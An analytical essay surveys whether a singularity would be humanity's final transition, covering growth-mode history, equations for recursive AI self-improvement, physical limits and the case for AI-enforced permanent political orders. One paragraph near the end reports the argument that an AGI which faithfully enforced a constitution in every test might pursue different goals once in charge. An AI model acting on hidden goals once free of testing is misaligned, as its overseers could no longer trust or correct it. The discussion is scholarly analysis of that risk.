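The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall objects that a growth rate must have a cause. He argues in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that growth modes arise from particular feedback loops. Farming let people settle in towns, where they could store food and trade more. Industry let machines make machines. Hall would predict the next growth rate from how fast minds could make minds, rather than from the size of earlier jumps. He uses computing as his guide and expects the economy to double in about a year, as computing's main measures do.

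Hall also dislikes jumps of constant size, because they lead to a mathematical singularity. He proposes that they shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 for farming to 60 for industry and 15 for the next mode. Dividing industry's 15-year doubling time by 15 gives one year, which matches his estimate from computing. He doesn't carry the series further, but the next jump would be a factor of about four, giving a doubling time of three months, and the one after that would be a factor of about one, which is no jump. His rule therefore allows only two more accelerations.

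The agreement with computing is fairly weak evidence, because a ratio can be calculated from any two numbers and this one depends on using 15 years for the industrial doubling time. With Hanson's fitted 6.3 years, the jumps are factors of 250 and 145, the next would be about 85, and the economy would then double about once a month. Hall calls his own estimate a shot in the dark.

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* partly answers Hall, though Hanson hasn't replied to him by name in these writings. Hanson agrees that a new growth mode probably appears when some blocked feedback loop becomes free to run. But if thousands of factors influence growth, there are millions of possible loops, and almost none has ever changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Being able to imagine a loop, including one in which minds improve minds, is therefore poor evidence that it will be the next to do so.

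He then proposes his own feedback loop. Factories can already make equipment worth as much as themselves within a few weeks or months, but they can't make the workers to run it. If machines could replace almost all workers, the equipment and its workforce could multiply together. Output would then be proportional to capital, which economists call an AK model, and the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

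This argument is better than the historical pattern, and it answers Hall on his own terms. It also makes the next transition less dependent on the pattern, since the estimate that the economy could double every month now comes from factories. But it supports only that transition. Nobody has identified a loop that would take the economy from doubling every month to doubling every few hours, so the case for a second transition still rests on the pattern alone.

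### The major transitions in evolution

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, lists a longer series of changes in how living things store information and pass it on. The list begins with the first replicating molecules to share a compartment. It continues through chromosomes, the genetic code, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, organisms with many kinds of cell, insect colonies, and finally human societies with language. In many of these changes, things that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Human liver cells, for example, descend from free-living cells but can't survive for long outside a body.

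Several of the changes clearly made later ones possible. Animals are built from cells with a nucleus, and both ant colonies and language required animals. But most lineages never go further. Bacteria have been around for more than three billion years and are still bacteria. Ants had colonies tens of millions of years before humans had language, and the colonies didn't lead to it. When another transition did follow, the wait could be very long. More than a billion years may have passed between the first cells and the first cells with a nucleus. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no general law that makes life grow more complex.

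The two series meet only at the origin of human culture, where the biologists' list ends and Hanson's human modes begin. Farming and industry, two of Hanson's three great changes, don't appear on the biologists' list. So the number of past transitions depends on what one counts, and one can't simply join the lists to get a longer series.

The biologists' criterion doesn't imply a final transition, because whatever a transition produces can later become part of something larger, as cells did. The process would end if all living things merged into a single individual, which would have nothing left to join, though it might still divide. In a later book for general readers, *The Origins of Life* (1999), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry suggested that electronic storage of information might be another change of the same kind. They said they didn't know whether electronic devices would one day replicate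 themselves, evolve and replace the life that made them.

Both series show that some very large changes were followed by others. Farming followed foraging, and industry followed farming, so anyone who thought that foraging or farming had settled human life permanently was wrong. This doesn't show that the next transition is likely to be followed by another, because in any series that ends, every member except the last has a successor. People living after the last transition would also see that none of the earlier ones had been final, but they would be wrong to conclude that another was coming.

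## Models of self-improving AI and the physical limits to growth

Hanson and Hall agree that a new growth mode needs a feedback loop. For a singularity, the usual candidate is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. Researchers have since modeled this loop with equations that give the conditions under which it speeds up, keeps a steady pace or fades.

### The simplest model

Let A be the capability of the best AI systems, and suppose that those systems do all the work of improving themselves. The simplest model is

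dA/dt = cA<sup>r</sup>

Here t is time, c is a constant that sets the pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If A starts at A<sub>0</sub>, dividing both sides by A<sup>r</sup> and integrating gives

A = [A<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup> + (1 − r)ct]<sup>1/(1−r)</sup>

for every value of r except 1. When r is 1, the solution is A = A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>ct</sup>.

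If r is between 0 and 1, the machines go on improving for ever, but each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at

t* = 1/[(r − 1)cA<sub>0</sub><sup>r−1</sup>]

At that moment A becomes infinite. With r equal to 2, this is the simplest version of the doomsday equation for population.

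For any r, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the previous one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
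| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

In this model, machines that can design better machines lead to an intelligence explosion only if r is above 1, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) also models the period before machines take over the work. While humans do the engineering, their intelligence stays constant, so A grows exponentially. Machines replace the engineers once they match human intelligence, and r jumps from 1 to 2. In Kendiukhov's example, computers start at a hundredth of human ability and double in performance every 18 months. They match human ability after about ten years, and their performance becomes infinite a little over two years later.

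Kendiukhov also gives a version in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A. In this version, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. We can't tell from present growth which version is right, because all of them produce the same exponential curve as long as humans do the engineering.

### Adding a ceiling

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a more realistic model includes a highest attainable capability, K:

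dA/dt = cA<sup>r</sup>(1 − A/K)

When A is far below K, the new factor is close to 1 and growth looks the same as before. As A approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops. The curve is S-shaped whether the original growth was exponential or hyperbolic.

Suppose that r is 2, A starts at 1, the first doubling takes about a year and the ceiling is 1,000. Without the ceiling, A would reach infinity after two years. With it, A is about 185 by then, passes 500 about four days later and reaches 990 about four days after that. As with Modis's S-shaped curve, there is little sign of the slowdown in the early stages. When A is 10, for example, the ceiling slows growth by only 1 per cent.

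### Why one explosion could lead to another

The ceiling in the equation may apply to one way of improving AI rather than to AI as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote the paper with eight other economists. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts".

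For example, suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, training still needs half as much as before. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process, which could start a new spurt.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought apply a similar idea to the whole industry behind AI and identify three feedback loops. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, and describe their numbers as very rough.

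| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI improves | Algorithms, training data and methods of use | The quality of chips | The number of chips |
| What starts the loop | AI can do the work of AI researchers | AI can do the research of chip companies | Robots can build and run chip factories, including the mining |
| Main delay | About three months to train a new model | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | Years to build factories |
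| Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | 50 per cent | 65 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Room for growth in effective compute | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>5</sup> with energy captured on Earth, and a further 10<sup>9</sup> with all the Sun's energy |

The probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Chip production has the highest probability because robots that build more robots would multiply, like the automated factories in Hanson's argument. In the simplest model this makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises r above 1.

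The software loop probably starts first, since AI companies can automate their own work without building anything. It ends when human or AI researchers have found most of the available improvements, or when further progress needs more computing power than exists. By then the AI may be capable enough to take over research on chips. Better chips would allow more experiments and support new kinds of software, so the software loop could speed up again. Robots that build factories could likewise speed up both the software and chip loops.

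An extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows how this could work. In it, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or T, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability until their efficiency equals T, after which capability stays at T<sup>2</sup>. If chip factories then increase T tenfold, this limit rises a hundredfold, and better algorithms can raise capability again.

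Whether people would experience one explosion or several depends mostly on timing. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues call bumpy, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows. The hardware loops take over later, slowly at first but eventually extremely fast. In between, people could easily think that the singularity was already over. In the rapid scenario, the software explosion is large enough to shorten the delays in making chips, so the hardware loops start before anyone notices a slowdown, and all three loops would look like one event.

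Whether each explosion would be a separate transition is also debatable. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold gain in effective compute with one step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the limited software explosion in the bumpy scenario would be one such step. An economy in which robots build robots would be a stronger candidate. Davidson and colleagues also admit that the choice of three loops is somewhat arbitrary, since each could be divided further.

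### Whether the software loop is running

AI companies now rely heavily on their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote all their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then used agents that could write entire files. An OpenAI chart discussed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. So AI helps to improve AI, but spending only measures how much researchers use it and can't tell us whether r is above 1.

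Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the index by about seven points. If each point made research about 15 per cent more productive, those seven points would roughly triple total research effort, enough to triple efficiency again. Progress would accelerate by itself above 15 per cent per point, but the loop would fade below that unless other inputs grew.

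The estimated productivity gain is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent multiply productivity by about four. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

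This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a true figure of two would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent. But they also assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while one estimate they cite is tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and the rest is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also believe the effect of each point is increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the loop's present strength.

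Tests of AI agents working alone suggest a weaker self-improvement loop. METR based its test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each extra 1 per cent of speed. METR gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimised and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and many researchers have observed that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging ones, meaning the easiest improvements.

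The loop therefore exists but is probably not yet self-sustaining. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and a co-author list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

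In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have never adequately supported. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed it. He considers that claim extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders need very strong evidence, and that showing it is physically possible isn't enough.

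He argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

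Bottlenecks further limit growth. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. New hardware also requires mines, factories and energy. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, which leaves little room to shrink them.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

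Thorstad finds the main philosophical defences too weak to overcome these doubts. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement, and gives several reasons why the difficulty might stay low. Thorstad accepts that some of Bostrom's examples could produce rapid gains for a while but sees no reason to think the gains would last.

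### Replies to Thorstad

Harder problems don't rule out acceleration if the number of researchers rises quickly enough. If each doubling of capability takes 50 per cent more work than the last but also doubles the number of AI researchers, each doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time while further improvements require more and more work.

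Thorstad's figures for computer chips can support his opponents. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure for the computing power that a dollar buys. If chips could do the research themselves, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of effort produced more than one doubling of output. That ratio will probably fall as chips approach physical limits, and past research effort included equipment as well as thought. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so it is unclear whether progress would accelerate.

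The argument from linear gains depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in that ratio, which is an equally reasonable scale. The feedback loop depends on how much better the machines become at research, which neither scale measures directly.

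In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that objections like Thorstad's have much less force against the weak version, which is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model in which, by default, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute.

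A reader of their draft objected that a thousand copies of one AI are not like a thousand different researchers, because the copies share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining an expert called Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few copies would be useful but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". This disagreement affects the result because r is lower if each additional copy contributes less than the last.

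Bottlenecks are Thorstad's strongest point. Cunningham and colleagues include them in their model and report inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. But an algorithm that becomes ten times faster and then stops improving has still gone through a period of rapid growth, and somebody may later remove the bottleneck. Thorstad's arguments therefore count much more against one long explosion than against several short ones with pauses between them.

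### How far growth could go

Both sides accept that physics sets an upper limit. Part of that limit comes from the energy that computation needs. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about a million times better before they reached this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

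The energy supply is also finite. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much as humanity now uses. Consumption would reach that level after 44 doublings, and any further energy would have to come from other sources, such as other stars.

The speed of light limits how quickly a civilisation could expand. If it spread in every direction at almost that speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. In the simplest model, this corresponds to an r of two-thirds, so proportional growth would slow even without other obstacles. A thousand years after setting out, the civilisation would need another 260 years to double its volume. After a million years, it would need another 260,000 years.

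An AI spreading through space would eventually reach a limit, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Galaxies now more than about 16 billion light-years away are receding so fast that nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach them, so the resources within reach are enormous but finite.

Exponential growth would soon run into physical limits. After about 233 doublings, an economy would be 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so that economy would have to produce more than today's entire output for every atom in the galaxy.

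| Doubling time | Growth by a factor of 10<sup>70</sup> | Growth from present energy use to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 8,100 years | 1,500 years |
| 15 years | 3,500 years | 660 years |
| 1 year | 233 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 19 years | 4 years |

Even growth of 2 per cent a year, which doubles an economy every 35 years, couldn't continue for as long as farming already has. At one doubling a month, an economy would reach the limit within about 19 years. Growth would actually have to stop much earlier, because even light could reach fewer than 200 stars in that time. An economy could postpone the limit by using energy more efficiently or producing things that people value more, but it would have to get 10<sup>70</sup> times as much value from roughly the same matter.

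Faster growth therefore reaches its limit sooner, so explosive growth can't be permanent. For the people or machines living through it, the slowdown could be as large a change as the explosion was. The curve alone doesn't show whether they would reach a stable plateau or collapse.

### Technological maturity

Bostrom calls the top of the curve technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. He conjectures that a civilisation will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology can provide, unless it effectively stops doing research. Different civilisations would end up making much the same discoveries, though perhaps in a different order.

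Maturity is the growth models' best candidate for a final state. As with the inflexion point on Sandberg's list, no comparable advance would remain. If every transition required a new ability, the last one would therefore come before the civilisation reached maturity or just as it did.

But technology limits what a civilisation can do without determining what it chooses. Suppose that a mature civilisation uses the energy of its star to simulate billions of happy lives. A few thousand years later, its rulers adopt a new philosophy that holds such lives to be worthless, so they shut down the simulations and turn the planets into gardens. Almost everything about how the inhabitants live has changed without any new invention. A war between two mature powers could be just as transformative, especially with weapons near the limit of what physics allows.

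Distance would make such changes more likely. Settlements a thousand light-years apart would wait two thousand years for a reply to a message, so their cultures could diverge long before anyone could reverse it. Physical conditions would change too, since the last stars will burn out in about 100 trillion years.

A defender of maturity as a final state could reply that a mature civilisation might be able to prevent unwanted changes in its own values. If so, exhausting technology would not be enough to make maturity final, because the civilisation would also need permanent institutions.

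### Lem's levels of intelligence

The growth equations treat capability as one quantity that rises smoothly. Stanisław Lem's novel *Golem XIV* (1981) instead presents intelligence as a series of levels separated by barriers. The novel consists largely of lectures by an American military supercomputer that has lost interest in war. According to the machine, a mind can grow within its level, but to pass a barrier it must reorganise itself completely, and it can't know beforehand whether the attempt will succeed. Minds on one level can't properly understand those above them.

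If Lem's machine is right, the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be only the first of several transitions. In terms of the equations, each level would have its own ceiling. Capability would rise quickly after a successful crossing and then level off, perhaps for a very long time, until some mind found a way to rebuild itself. Technological maturity might also be less final than it seemed, because a mind on one level could believe it had discovered everything useful when it had only reached the limit of its understanding.

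This is a novelist's speculation, and progress in AI has so far looked smoother. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch index have risen by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, across many orders of magnitude. The data cover only systems that people have built by broadly similar methods, so they can't rule out a barrier at higher levels.

The series could also stop early if no mind managed to cross the next barrier. Towards the end of Lem's novel, the supercomputer goes silent, and the people who worked with it can't tell whether it has moved to a higher level or destroyed itself in the attempt.

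## Whether the order that follows could become permanent

Even at technological maturity, a civilisation could keep changing unless it had an order that nobody inside or outside it could undo. Several philosophers and AI researchers think advanced machines might make such an order possible for the first time. Their argument is the best reason to think a singularity could be the last great political and moral change.

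### A single order at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Even a moral code would count if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had to join and the whole world then acted together.

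A singleton doesn't have to control daily life. It could be a machine that enforces a few rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, so discreetly that people hardly notice. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were a colony on Mars outside its control.

Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But the trend has had large reversals. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up.

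He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they began. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A singleton would face no such pressure because there would be no other countries, so a bad one might last as long as a good one.

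### How machines could preserve an order

Bostrom dealt with stability in a few sentences. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically feasible to keep an institution faithful to its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

By their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can keep changing. For example, a society that could never escape a cycle of booms and crashes would be locked in. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel had earlier proposed a narrower definition, which required an AGI singleton whose values did not change.

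Rulers today lose control of the future because they die, their heirs disagree with them, and officials reinterpret their instructions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to avoid these problems. It would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give the AGI authority over the police and the army, which by then might consist largely of robots. Copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from accidents.

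The working versions would have to learn new things, and learning might change their goals. To check, the government could start up an original copy and ask it whether the working versions were still following the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

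Digital minds also wouldn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A gentler method would be to design the next generation to agree with the present one. A regime whose citizens sincerely supported it would need no secret police, so the most stable dictatorship might look quite free to the people living in it.

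### How often copying errors would get through

In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden calculated how much redundancy would keep a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, intact for a billion years. He began with a reported error rate for ordinary computer memory. At this rate, the chance that a given bit flips by accident is

p = 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per day

or about once in 180 million years. A bit with no backup would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through a billion years unchanged.

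Now suppose that the computer keeps five copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to match the majority. An error survives only if three of the five flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance of this for one bit on one day is

10p<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>−32</sup>

A billion years has 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> days. Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives about 0.0001 expected errors in the whole petabyte. The table shows how quickly extra copies help.

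| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a petabyte over a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | About 2 million |
| 5 | About 0.0001 |
| 7 | About 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

An earthquake or a careless deletion could destroy a whole data centre, so Finnveden would also keep the data at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and engineers restore it within a day, the chance of all five failing together in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Five copies at each of five sites take up 25 times the storage of a single copy.

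One reader asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for backups could still compete with less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need this much protection for only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He also suggested that random errors might act like cancer, splitting an institution into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily conquer. If so, the civilisation's rivals would have much the same reason to prevent errors.

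The calculation assumes that failures happen independently, which is reasonable for cosmic rays but not for wars, software bugs or a decision by the operators to edit every copy. If an event that would corrupt all the copies has a one-in-a-billion chance each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a billion years is 63 per cent, however many copies there are. Accidental drift is therefore the easiest threat to remove, and a locked-in order would be much more likely to end because of something intelligent beings did.

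### Short-term control that extends itself

An order might become permanent even if its founders could at first secure it for only a few years. MacAskill describes a world government that can very probably hold power for ten years. During those ten years it develops the means to hold power for another twenty, during those twenty it develops the means to hold power for another forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

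Whether a government could last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent every ten years, the government would more likely than not be gone within 140 years. If the first period were ten years and each later one were twice as long as the last, a billion years would take only 27 periods. With a 5 per cent risk in each period, the government would have about a 25 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk also halved each time, to 2.5 per cent in the second period and 1.25 per cent in the third, its chance would be about 90 per cent.

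### Old goals in a world they did not anticipate

Instructions can become unclear even if the file containing them is preserved exactly. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and a citizen then makes a thousand copies of her mind. The text doesn't settle whether she has one vote or a thousand and one. The government could start up the original AGI and ask it, but its designers never prepared it for the question, and its answer might depend on how officials described the situation.

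Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that something an AGI learns or experiences might occasionally change its values. This could happen if AGI stores its values as people seem to, in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If it instead kept its goals in a separate part of the system, engineers could protect that part while it learned freely.

The founders also have to give the machine the right goals to begin with. According to Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want outside the training context. If they are right, an AGI that faithfully enforced a constitution in every test might do something else once it was in charge. The resulting order could still be permanent, but it would serve the machine's goals rather than the founders'.

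A reader of the lock-in paper raised a harder problem, using the example of a civilisation that has committed itself forever to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from seeing the mistake. A majority vote can correct an error that only one copy makes, but every copy makes this one, so every reviewer approves the design. The civilisation then starts to produce something other than pleasure while believing that its values are unchanged.

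Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested having many different people and AIs review important arguments and repeating the reasoning under different conditions. He thought a civilisation could, as an extreme measure, forbid all its AIs to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, but that this was a bad idea. The reader doubted that technology and philosophy could be kept apart, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also argued that the losses from fixing a civilisation's values matter as much as whether it can be done, because few founders would choose to do it if the only reliable way wasted 99 per cent of what the civilisation could have achieved.

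### Competition within and beyond the order

Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, is too quick to infer that machines that never die would have values that never change. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can already outlive all their members, and that their values often change a great deal. It adds that software is also immortal, yet "consistently rots".

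Software is a better example than firms. Firms change partly because their staff retire and die, which AGI would prevent. But an old program stops working even when every bit of it is intact, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. An institution that preserved itself exactly would face the same problem unless it could also control its surroundings.

Hanson adds that immortality doesn't bring power. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet they compete constantly. For one set of values to last forever, its holders would have to stay loyal to it and defeat everyone else. He doubts that any group will gain a large enough lead to do this. Competition could also end in stability, because the fittest values might eventually spread everywhere, but he expects this to take much longer than lock-in under a central authority.

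Finnveden accepted in the online discussion that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in, but he thought there was also a real chance that the powers would agree on a permanent compromise or that each would make itself stable. MacAskill explains that two countries could maintain such a compromise by building their military and police AIs to obey a treaty and letting each other inspect the machines to confirm that they would. The world's basic arrangements might then be as fixed as they would be under a single ruler.

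Distance makes a single ruler less likely. A government on Earth could not respond quickly to a rebellion a thousand light-years away. Even if each settled star system had only a one-in-a-million chance of ever breaking away, a civilisation with 100 billion of them should expect about 100,000 secessions. By Bostrom's definition, one independent settlement within reach is enough to end the singleton.

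However, secession might not change much if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks is plausible. He thinks that in that case, whoever held a system at the start could keep it indefinitely. A rebel system would be safe from the centre but unable to conquer its neighbours, so the order would lose some territory and continue everywhere else.

Under those conditions, much would depend on who reached space first. A November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. One of the speakers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but hold back from using them.

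No government on Earth can remove the threat of alien civilisations in advance. Hanson estimates that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". He is right in the strict sense that an order that aliens overthrow is not final. But a billion years is longer than animals have existed, so such an order would be effectively permanent for almost everyone who lived under it.

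### Regimes and religions that claimed to be eternal

The first emperor of China expected his descendants to rule for ten thousand generations, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years after he united the country. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. The Soviet anthem called the union of republics unbreakable, but the republics separated in 1991. The religion of ancient Egypt lasted more than three thousand years before Christianity replaced it.

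An order would need a yearly risk of collapse below about seven in ten billion to have an even chance of surviving for a billion years. A religion that lasts three thousand years has a yearly risk of roughly one in three thousand, which is almost half a million times higher. Even the most durable human institutions are therefore far less stable than lock-in requires.

MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. He thinks the main causes of upheaval, including death, invention and foreign rivals, could all end. This is fair because none of the fallen regimes had machines that could enforce a constitution forever. The historical record is better evidence about whether rulers would want permanence, and on that point it mostly supports him.

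He cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938 killed around a million people. These rulers wanted to eliminate rival beliefs, but their success was often temporary. The Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation less than two centuries after Catharism disappeared.

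Immortality would strengthen the motive to make a regime permanent. A ruler who expects to live for a million years can want a stable regime out of self-interest, while one who expects to die needs an ideology or a family as a reason to care about the distant future. MacAskill adds that people of almost any outlook can think it reckless not to lock in their values, because their worst enemies could rule one day.

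Some founders would still leave room for change. The framers of the American constitution included a procedure for amending it, and their successors used it to abolish slavery, which the original text had protected. MacAskill favours a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then spends centuries debating what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. He recognises that this requires locking in some institutions to keep worse ones out. Hanson thinks this is the most dangerous part of the plan, because an authority strong enough to protect the debate could also decide its result.

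### Whether a singularity would lead to lock-in

The claim that a permanent order is possible has the most support. Error correction works, nothing in physics seems to forbid a machine that reliably pursues the goals it was given, and Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an order is technically feasible. The main doubts are about whether goals can survive new knowledge, and even there the difficulty may only be the resources needed to preserve them.

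The claim that lock-in is likely is much weaker, because several uncertain conditions must hold together. Somebody has to gain enough power or reach a binding agreement, want the result to last, build machines that share the intended goals, and keep out every later challenger. Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

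MacAskill doesn't claim that lock-in is certain either. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third, which would leave about two-thirds unresolved in 2100. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

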